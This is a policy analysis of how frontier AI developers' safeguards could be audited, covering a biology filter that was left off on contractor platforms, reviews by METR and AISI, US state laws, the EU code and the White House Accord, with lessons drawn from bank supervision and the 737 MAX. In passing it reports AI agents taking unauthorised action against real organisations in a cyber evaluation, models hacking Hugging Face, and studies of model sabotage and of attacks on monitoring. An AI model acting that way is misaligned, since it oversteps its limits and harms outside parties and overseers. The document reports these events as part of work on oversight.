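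Safeguards that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. A filter might pass its test, and a monitoring system might pass another in which it receives all the traffic. If the finished product sends the monitor only the traffic that the filter has processed, switching off the filter leaves the monitor with nothing to check. An auditor with two good test reports would not know this unless she tested the assembled product.

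The last error is to overlook the security of the model itself. The filter runs on the company's own servers, between the user and the model, so a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter. An auditor who examines only the product may therefore praise a strong filter at a company that protects the model poorly.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. This is a sound goal, but it makes audits slower and more expensive, and few auditors have all the skills it requires. A narrower audit is still useful if its report lists the platforms, versions and settings it covers, so that readers can see what it leaves out.

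### Outside reviews so far

In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field and found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Their contracts were usually confidential, their results covered a single point in time, and they seldom examined safeguards or company procedures. The exceptions included Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models and an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

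METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has gone furthest in reviewing a company's reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. It gave METR all the text redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first AAL-1 audits. In March 2026 METR published a similar review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026).

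Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR published both its original review and one updated after Anthropic revised its text, with an appendix on the differences. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk one step, to low, although its models had also become more capable.

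These reviews show that an outsider with no power to compel anything can publicly contradict a developer. They belong near AAL-1 on the scale. METR saw unredacted documents, which Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2. But it mainly assessed a written argument, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence she gathers over months.

They also concerned sabotage and automated research, so they did not test the biology filter. Anthropic designed its Risk Reports to cover deployment safeguards and security controls as well as the models. By the time it published the February report, the filter had been off on the contractor platforms for nine months. METR's objections were correct and useful, but its review covered a different section, so it could not have uncovered the gap.

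AISI has come closer to examining the filter itself. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards under voluntary arrangements, and in July 2026 it described attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. AISI has the expertise for this work, and the companies do not choose AISI from among competing auditors. But the work is mostly evaluation. A successful attack reveals a weakness in the filter, while an audit would also establish whether the company runs the filter everywhere and who may turn it off.

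In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This is better than letting managers make those decisions about reviews of their own work. But Mowshowitz reports that the trust did not request a review of the August report, so the public account of the contractor gap comes from Anthropic, which caused the gap.

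### Letting auditors in

Developers have good reasons to keep details of a filter secret. Anthropic redacts text from its public reports that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. A list of the requests that a filter misses would help an attacker. Deeper access also gives people more opportunities to steal a model or tamper with it.

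Outside testers can cause harm themselves. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations and acknowledges that work remains. Anthropic's three incidents also happened in environments run by outside partners. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices. This is reasonable, but a developer could use such conditions to keep out testers it dislikes.

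*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that security concerns should not prevent safety-critical evaluations. It recommends that developers and evaluators agree on common levels of access. Black-box access lets a tester only send requests and read the answers, white-box access also lets her examine the model's inner workings, and grey-box access lies between the two. At each level, she should receive only the access and data her task requires.

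Besides on-site work under a non-disclosure agreement, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors devices that the developer monitors. They also point out that companies preparing a merger already let separate "clean teams" read each other's secrets. A secure test environment can protect both sides, because the auditor cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the test questions and prepare for them. Anthropic and AISI have tried such an environment, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

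Most of these precautions concern the content of the filter and the model. Information about the controls is much less sensitive. To find a gap like the one at Anthropic, an auditor needs a list of the platforms, the filter's setting on each, the approvals for every exemption, and the daily totals of requests answered and requests filtered. She can compare those totals without reading any questions about biology.

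## Frontier AI laws and the White House Accord: what the texts require

METR and AISI could review Anthropic's work because Anthropic gave them access. California and New York have laws on frontier developers, the EU has a detailed code of practice for them, and six companies signed a pledge at the White House in September 2026. All of these texts deal with safeguards or controls in some form. They differ more on whether an outsider has to check these measures and what that outsider is entitled to see.

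### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists ten topics that a large developer must address in a published "frontier AI framework". The topics include safeguards, such as measures against catastrophic risks and security for unreleased models. They also include controls, such as reviewing those measures before a release, responding to incidents and making sure that staff follow the framework.

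One of the ten topics is the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The developer must describe its approach but does not have to hire anyone. When it releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) qualifies this involvement with "if any", and a developer could truthfully report that it used no outside evaluators.

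SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. This makes published promises legally binding, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, to assess what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to. The law contains no such criteria, so both vague and precise frameworks can comply.

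The filter against biological weapons was off for eleven months on Anthropic's contractor platforms, a case that helps show what the law covers. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition requires death, injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A disabled filter with no known misuse does not qualify. The summaries published with a new model cover its deployment, which the law defines to exclude giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exception probably covers contractors who rate a model's answers.

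The law also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic did not know about the gap. The company would have broken the law if its framework had promised a filter on those platforms, but the state would still have had to discover the violation. SB 53 protects employees who report such violations, but employees can report a gap only after someone notices it.

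Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and roughly the minimum cost of a moderately thorough audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels.

### New York: almost the same text

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 replaced most of it with wording close to that of California's law. The amending bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains the same ten topics as California's law and the same phrase about using third parties.

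| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| The framework must describe | how the developer "approaches" the ten topics | "in detail" how it "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the regulator accepts |
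| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required audits, but the enacted laws do not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of RAISE required a third-party audit and protected whistleblowers, and that the final act does neither. LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, still describes SB 53 as requiring annual independent audits, though the enacted text has no such requirement.

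New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, has broader powers than California's. It can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably require developers to publish their outside evaluators' findings. An order to hire an auditor would be easier to challenge in court, because the office's power to add duties concerns reporting and the legislature had already dropped the audit requirement. The office can also charge large developers for its running costs, whereas New York City's consumer agency got no new resources for its bias-audit law.

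### The audit clause in SB 1047

California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. From January 2026, their developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they complied with the bill's safety requirements.

The clause specified most of what the later laws leave open. It would have given the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report would have had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority, and list any violations found. The developer would have published a redacted version and given the attorney general the full one on request. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could have been fined.

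A state agency would also have had to write binding rules on the auditors' independence and methods, but only by January 2027, a year after the audit duty began. The developer would still have chosen and paid its auditor, and the bill did not provide for anyone to repeat part of the audit. A bad report would have given the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, but would not by itself have stopped a release. The bill separately prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

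Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence of whether he would have accepted its audit requirement alone. In *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*, the lawyers Silberman and Craig (2025) count mandatory audits among the controversial provisions of the 2024 proposals. A Michigan bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 4668, would also require large developers to get yearly audits.

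### Outside evaluators in the EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to show compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did that summer, must still meet the Act's duties.

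A signatory defines in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends the results and its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. It must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been properly assessed. It can also skip the outside tests if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

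To qualify, evaluators must know the relevant field of risk, have experience testing models, keep their own systems secure and agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on their questions.

These outside tests are evaluations, not audits. Under the code, someone who tested the public version of Claude in 2025 would not have had to ask where else the model was being used. The code calls for signatories to have something like an internal audit function check their risk management, but it requires outside assurance of this only where appropriate.

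The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. The Office can demand more information and run its own evaluation of the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A private evaluator's bad finding therefore matters more in the EU than in California, where the company may have no evaluator and risks a much smaller fine.

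### Four layers on two pages

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

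webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the wording closely. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
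2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord covers more of the chain than SB 53 or RAISE does, because it includes an outside check. But its first layer is mostly about monitoring. Apart from the promise about hacking, the accord does not name any safeguard a company must have. A developer could accurately measure that its model is very helpful to someone building a biological weapon, then release it without a filter. Its monitoring would have worked as intended, and an auditor who followed the wording of the third layer could confirm this.

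A second weakness of the phrase "as intended" is that the company decides what a control is meant to do. Unlike a financial auditor, an auditor under the accord could test only how a control operates, not its design. An auditor who found the contractor gap would have to report a failure if the developer had meant its filter to cover every platform, but the same gap would pass if the developer had decided in advance to exempt contractors.

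The second layer depends on how much authority the team has. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The accord requires companies to "empower" their teams, but does not specify whether a team can stop a release or must be separate from the people who build the models.

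The accord also doesn't specify what level of assurance the outside auditor must provide or the minimum access she must have, and it names only the board committee as a recipient of her report. Its stated aim is to give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence", yet the public may learn only that an auditor exists. A board committee can be formally independent and still depend on one person. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who press him too hard.

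State law could make parts of the pledge enforceable. If a large developer commits to a yearly outside audit in its framework, SB 53 requires it to keep that commitment, and RAISE will do the same from January. The developer could later drop the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Both laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed a clean audit would risk a fine.

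### Auditors first, standards later

The accord set no deadlines, but in December 2026 the White House published dates that its AI task force had agreed with the six companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took xAI's place among the six. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
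| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines and still have no audit report at the end of 2027.

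The auditor also starts a month before the standards they will presumably audit against are in place. SB 1047 used the same order. Starting early lets the auditor warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to test, but an auditor who helps write the standard will later be judging their own work. The EU's rules for auditing large platforms exclude firms that recently helped develop the controls under review, but the accord has no such rule.

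A fast audit would not be very informative either. Suppose a company introduces a weekly check on January 31 that its filter is running on every platform, and the auditor reports at the end of April, after 13 checks. A check that fails in one week out of five on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of running for 13 weeks without a failure (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Auditors will therefore be able to assess the design of the controls better than their reliability in the first reports. This supports setting a deadline for a first report on design and a later one for a report on operation, rather than omitting deadlines altogether.

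### Who may call themselves an auditor

The most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, an assessor that may have helped design the controls agrees to a narrow scope, runs some tests and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system.

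Desai discloses in her article that her company provides accredited AI assurance. Another auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both would probably gain business from strict entry requirements. But anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord, and X's change of auditor under the Digital Services Act shows that companies can replace an auditor that criticises them. Their commercial interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the solutions they propose than the problem they describe.

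Defenders of the accord describe it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that "this is a start." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

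This defence is stronger for the missing qualifications than for publication and conflicts of interest. Hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer, so a strict definition written in September might have excluded the few people who know how. But a company doesn't need a mature audit profession to publish a report's scope and conclusion, or to avoid hiring the firm that built its controls. Without published reports, outsiders will also struggle to learn enough from the first round of audits to improve the second.

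Trump defended self-policing by arguing that frontier models are very complex and therefore hard for outsiders to "get into". That is a fair point about how much an auditor can achieve in a few weeks. But customers and the public find the models at least as hard to understand, which is why they would need an auditor.

Some critics want a different approach altogether. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race between developers would reduce the risks, Duball reports. Outside audits are compatible with all of these measures. A court could use a good audit report as evidence, and a regulator could use it to decide where to look first.

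### Accrediting the auditors

Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Accreditation is probably the quickest to introduce on a large scale, because accreditation bodies already accredit firms that certify companies under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. It would keep out firms with no relevant skills or no procedure for handling conflicts of interest.

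Accreditation would not show that a particular audit was any good. TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated body throughout the years when it missed PIP's fraud, and Gujarat's audit firms were certified. An accreditor mostly examines a firm's procedures and staff, and watches some of its work. It also needs to be able to recognize competence. Desai accepts that attacking a model and examining a company's controls take different skills, and that people with one set of skills are not automatically qualified to judge everything. Accreditors could accredit teams for separate tasks, so that a firm with no biologists could check a developer's approval records but not the developer's biology filter.

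Strict requirements could also shut out small research groups such as METR, which have experience with frontier models but no history as audit firms. Temporary accreditation based on past work would reduce this problem.

Desai points to a new joint scheme from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly tests suit products that change often, but the scheme was not designed for the catastrophic risks that concern frontier developers most.

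### A public overseer

A public overseer would check the audits, as the PCAOB does for financial audits. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for boards that set and update the standards for AI audits, and warns that separate national efforts are likely to overlap. To check whether auditors follow the standards, a board would also need the right to see their working papers and repeat their tests.

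The PCAOB can review only a sample of audits, but there are so few frontier AI companies that an overseer could review every audit. With six signatories each audited once a year, repeating a fifth of the work in every audit would cost $1.2 million a year in total, assuming that each audit costs $1 million and that repeating a fifth of it costs a fifth as much. Finding staff would be harder than funding the reviews. The people able to repeat these tests already work for the developers, the auditors or institutes such as AISI, and an overseer that borrowed them would need its own strict rules on conflicts of interest.

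Congress could create such a body, but Duball describes it as deadlocked on AI, and Trump opposes federal legislation. New York's new office could be a modest start, since it already has a way to charge developers for its costs. It would first need a law that requires audits, or at least a law that gives it access to the voluntary audits.

### Licensed private verifiers

A third proposal would give private organisations the auditor's job and part of the regulator's. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license these organisations to write detailed rules and check developers against them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have called this a regulatory market. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a version of the idea for AI. The attorney general would license the private verifiers,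 and developers they certified would get some protection against lawsuits.

Private verifiers are appealing because they can change their tests within weeks of a new kind of attack, while a legislature or a standards committee takes years. They can also offer salaries closer to what AI developers pay.

But verifiers would compete for developers' business, like the audit firms under Gujarat's old system, so the government would have to notice when one became lenient and revoke its licence. When the harm is rare, outcomes are a poor guide to leniency. Suppose developers approved by a strict verifier have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those approved by a lenient one have a 0.5 percent chance. After ten years, the strict verifier has a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 95 percent chance. The regulator would very likely see two clean records,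 even though one verifier had allowed five times the risk.

Protection from lawsuits makes such leniency more dangerous because it weakens another check on the developer. A legislature that wants licensed verifiers could leave liability unchanged until it has some evidence that they do their job. The regulator could gather that evidence by repeating some of their tests. It could also have a developer plant a harmless fault, such as a disabled filter on a platform with no real users, and see whether the verifier reports it.

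## Regimes that do not rely on private audits: public inspection, liability and disclosure

Accreditation, public oversight and licensing are ways to improve private checks, but governments also regulate without private checks. They send their own examiners into banks, leave many dangerous products largely to the courts, and sometimes only require companies to publish information. If any of these methods works well enough alone, an AI law can be effective without mandatory audits.

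### Why somebody has to check

A rule reduces harm only if the safeguards it requires work in practice. The company that runs them usually knows the most about them, but a release date or a possible fine gives it reasons to overstate how well they work. The argument for mandatory audits is that a regulator therefore needs evidence that does not come from the company alone.

A company's report on its own safeguards can be wrong even if the company is honest. Anthropic, for example, believed that its biology filter covered the contractor platforms when it did not, and an honest report would have repeated that mistake. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued to banks on managing their statistical models, warns that people who use a model rarely challenge results that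 favour them, and that a model's developer cannot be the only source on its quality.

Companies also lose customers and lawsuits when their products fail, and many are careful for that reason. But a regulator that sees only their reports can't tell which companies are careful.

This argument supports independent verification, which could come from a private auditor, an inspector, a court, an insurer or a researcher with the right data. The 2011 guidance suggests a way to compare them. It calls for banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which depends on the checker's incentive to find errors, competence to find them and influence to get them fixed.

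### Two field agents for nearly 500 lenders

The best evidence on public inspection comes from September 1983, when the regional supervisor of thrifts (US lenders that mainly finance homes) moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, largely for the better airport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of those who moved were field agents, and they had to watch nearly 500 thrifts. A few years later, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

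The rules stayed the same, and thrifts in other regions kept their supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the two groups. Before the move, risky property investments made up about 7.5 percent of assets at the affected thrifts. Afterward, that share rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at thrifts elsewhere. The extra risk-taking stopped in 1986, when other regions lent up to 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. Commercial banks in the same states had a different supervisor and did not follow this pattern, so the local economy is unlikely to explain the difference.

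The extra risk mattered because thrifts had little capital, about 3.5 percent of assets on average, so a typical thrift with $100 million of assets could absorb $3.5 million of losses. If it added $5 million of risky loans and lost a fifth of that money, it would lose more than a quarter of its capital. More of the affected thrifts failed, and their failures cost the public insurance fund more. Companies with more to lose might have reacted less to the missing inspectors.

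Inspection also does not seem to slow banks' growth much. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* found that banks that received extra attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district held safer loans, but grew no more slowly and were no less profitable.

### Bank examiners and the models they supervise

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that used a model to decide who got a loan was expected to have it validated, generally by people who had neither built nor used it. The bank was also expected to log every change to the model and track how often staff overruled it. If loan officers often overruled the model and were usually right, it probably needed rebuilding. Public examiners provided the outside check on these controls.

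In April 2026 the regulators replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps the idea of effective challenge but is less demanding.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| How often | A review of every model at least once a year | Depends on the model and how often it changes |
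| If validation finds serious flaws | Do not use the model, or only under very tight limits | Consider adjusting or rebuilding it |
| Mainly relevant to | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask banks how they use such systems. Until they issue something more specific, each bank decides what controls these systems need.

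Another rule, in force since November 2, limits what examiners can demand. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) lets them issue a formal finding only for a violation of law or for an imprudent practice that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund. They can mention lesser weaknesses informally, and the bank decides what to do about them. For example, if a bank can't show who approved a change to its loan model, an examiner can only offer advice unless she can connect the missing approval to such harm or to a violation of law. The Federal Reserve did not join this rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

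The regulators want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of paperwork. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 partly supports this view. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, yet examiners made no formal finding about its interest-rate risk until November 2022. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed that risk.

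The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limit for long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it eliminated the breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, but the risk remained. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement on what the bank had to fix, and that the bank failed before they delivered it.

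A Federal Reserve summary of the same review lists a greater burden of proof on supervisors among the policy changes that had slowed them down. The 2026 rule puts a similar burden into regulation, so it could slow them again. A private audit did not help either, as KPMG approved the bank's accounts two weeks before it collapsed.

State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, may fill part of the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to scrap their new limits on bank examiners because of AI risks.

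### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, a power that bank examiners don't have over banks' models. But the FAA relies on manufacturers for much of the certification work. Boeing managed and paid the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing more than quadrupled how far the software could move the stabilizer on the tail. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know the full extent of the change, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that crews would react to a malfunction within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot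 had taken more than ten seconds to react and called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that several Boeing employees with FAA duties knew about the test pilot's reaction time and did not tell the agency.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had all the legal power it needed, but some of its most important evidence came from Boeing, the company it was supposed to check. Boeing's employees were able to find the problem but had weak incentives to report it. In a 2016 internal survey, about four in ten respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

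The FAA had delegated work for decades, and US passenger airlines went more than nine years without a fatal crash before 2018. Delegation may therefore be acceptable for familiar parts but much riskier for new ones. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating the review of critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. A government that lets AI developers run official tests could similarly run the tests of new safeguards itself.

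### Testing frontier models before release

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the US government to check frontier models (PPC Land, 2026). Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out any licensing requirement, which Just Security argues the administration could not lawfully have created without a statute.

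Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, using export controls, which normally restrict what foreigners may buy or use. Anthropic could offer the models again from July 1. Under government pressure, OpenAI then initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations. It cooperated but objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the testing framework in early August without publishing it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

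These interventions had far more influence than any audit of a frontier developer so far. METR can publicly contradict Anthropic, but it can't take a model off the market. The NSA also has expertise in cyberattacks that few private auditors could match. However, PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, an adviser in the previous administration, who complains that the government did not hire the experts it needed and calls its approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based".

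The government published neither its criteria nor its conclusions, so outsiders can't tell whether the two models were dangerous in June, whether withdrawing them prevented serious harm, or what had changed 19 days later. They also can't rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and a federal court had blocked the blacklisting as retaliation. It would help if the government published the categories it tested, its threshold for intervening and a short conclusion. It could still keep the test questions secret.

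The tests also cover only part of the problem. A month of testing before a release can show what a model can do, but not whether the company will keep its safeguards running afterwards. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a failure to keep safeguards running. The framework's tests also concern cyberattacks, not biology.

### When liability deters

Courts can also verify a company's claims. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over internal documents, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Liability works well for harms like a missed patient in the hospital example, because the victim knows that the harm occurred, medical records help establish its cause, and the hospital can pay.

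The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why liability alone is not enough when a company can't pay for the harm or may escape a lawsuit. A developer that cares only about money would compare the cost of a safeguard with the damages it expects to avoid:

damages avoided = reduction in the chance of harm × amount the developer can pay × chance of being held liable

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.05 percent. It prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, well above its cost. But a developer worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $5 million a year in expected liability, and the developer would leave it out. The saving drops to $2.5 million if victims have a 50 percent chance of proving their case, and to about $1.2 million if they also have to wait ten years for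 the money and the developer discounts future payments at 8 percent a year.

Causation would be especially hard to prove in misuse cases. An attacker might have used three models, a textbook and a friend's advice, and the developer's logs might be missing, as they were for the contractor platforms. A legislature could make developers liable without proof of negligence, which would help victims unless the company is bankrupt.

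Even a company that can pay damages may not be careful enough. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion and were clearly connected to MCAS, so Boeing had a strong financial reason to fix the software beforehand. Its managers probably did not believe the software would cause a crash. Liability deters companies only from taking risks that their managers recognise, and an outside check can help managers recognise them.

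### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. In the nineteenth century, US insurers began inspecting steam boilers before agreeing to cover them. A law that required AI developers to carry insurance might similarly lead insurers to inspect them, without specifying what the insurers should check.

Insurance can increase risk-taking unless its price reflects the risk. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* cites evidence from the early 1900s that thrifts took more risk once they had deposit insurance. The paper's own analysis found that institutions with more to gain from lower premiums were more likely to become or remain safe, though some gamed the rules instead.

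Insurers can estimate premiums for privacy breaches or faulty medical advice from past claims. They have almost no past claims for catastrophes, and they limit how much they will pay for them. If a policy covers the first $500 million of the catastrophe above, the safeguard saves the insurer only $250,000 a year in expected payments, so the insurer would not spend $1 million on a moderately thorough audit to check that the safeguard is running.

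AI insurance also has gaps. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave much of the risk uncovered. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit coverage from frontier developers that sell to them. Such coverage would help compensate victims of ordinary failures, but insurers would have little reason to check for the rarest and worst failures.

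### Who can act on what is published

Disclosure costs the government the least of these methods because it leaves the checking to readers, who have to be able to understand the information, verify it, and act on it.

Public disclosure did not lead Silicon Valley Bank to reduce its risks in time. The economist Paul Kupiec told the Senate that anyone could see the bank's condition in the reports it had to file with regulators. Kupiec (2023) concluded from those reports that the bank was probably insolvent by early March 2023 if its assets were valued at market prices. Large depositors had a strong reason to read the reports because their money was mostly uninsured, but most of them stayed until March 9 and then withdrew over $40 billion in one day.

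Companies also influence which figures people see. According to *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, most US banks still described interest-rate risk only by its effect on earnings, although rising rates had also destroyed much of the value of the failed bank's bonds.

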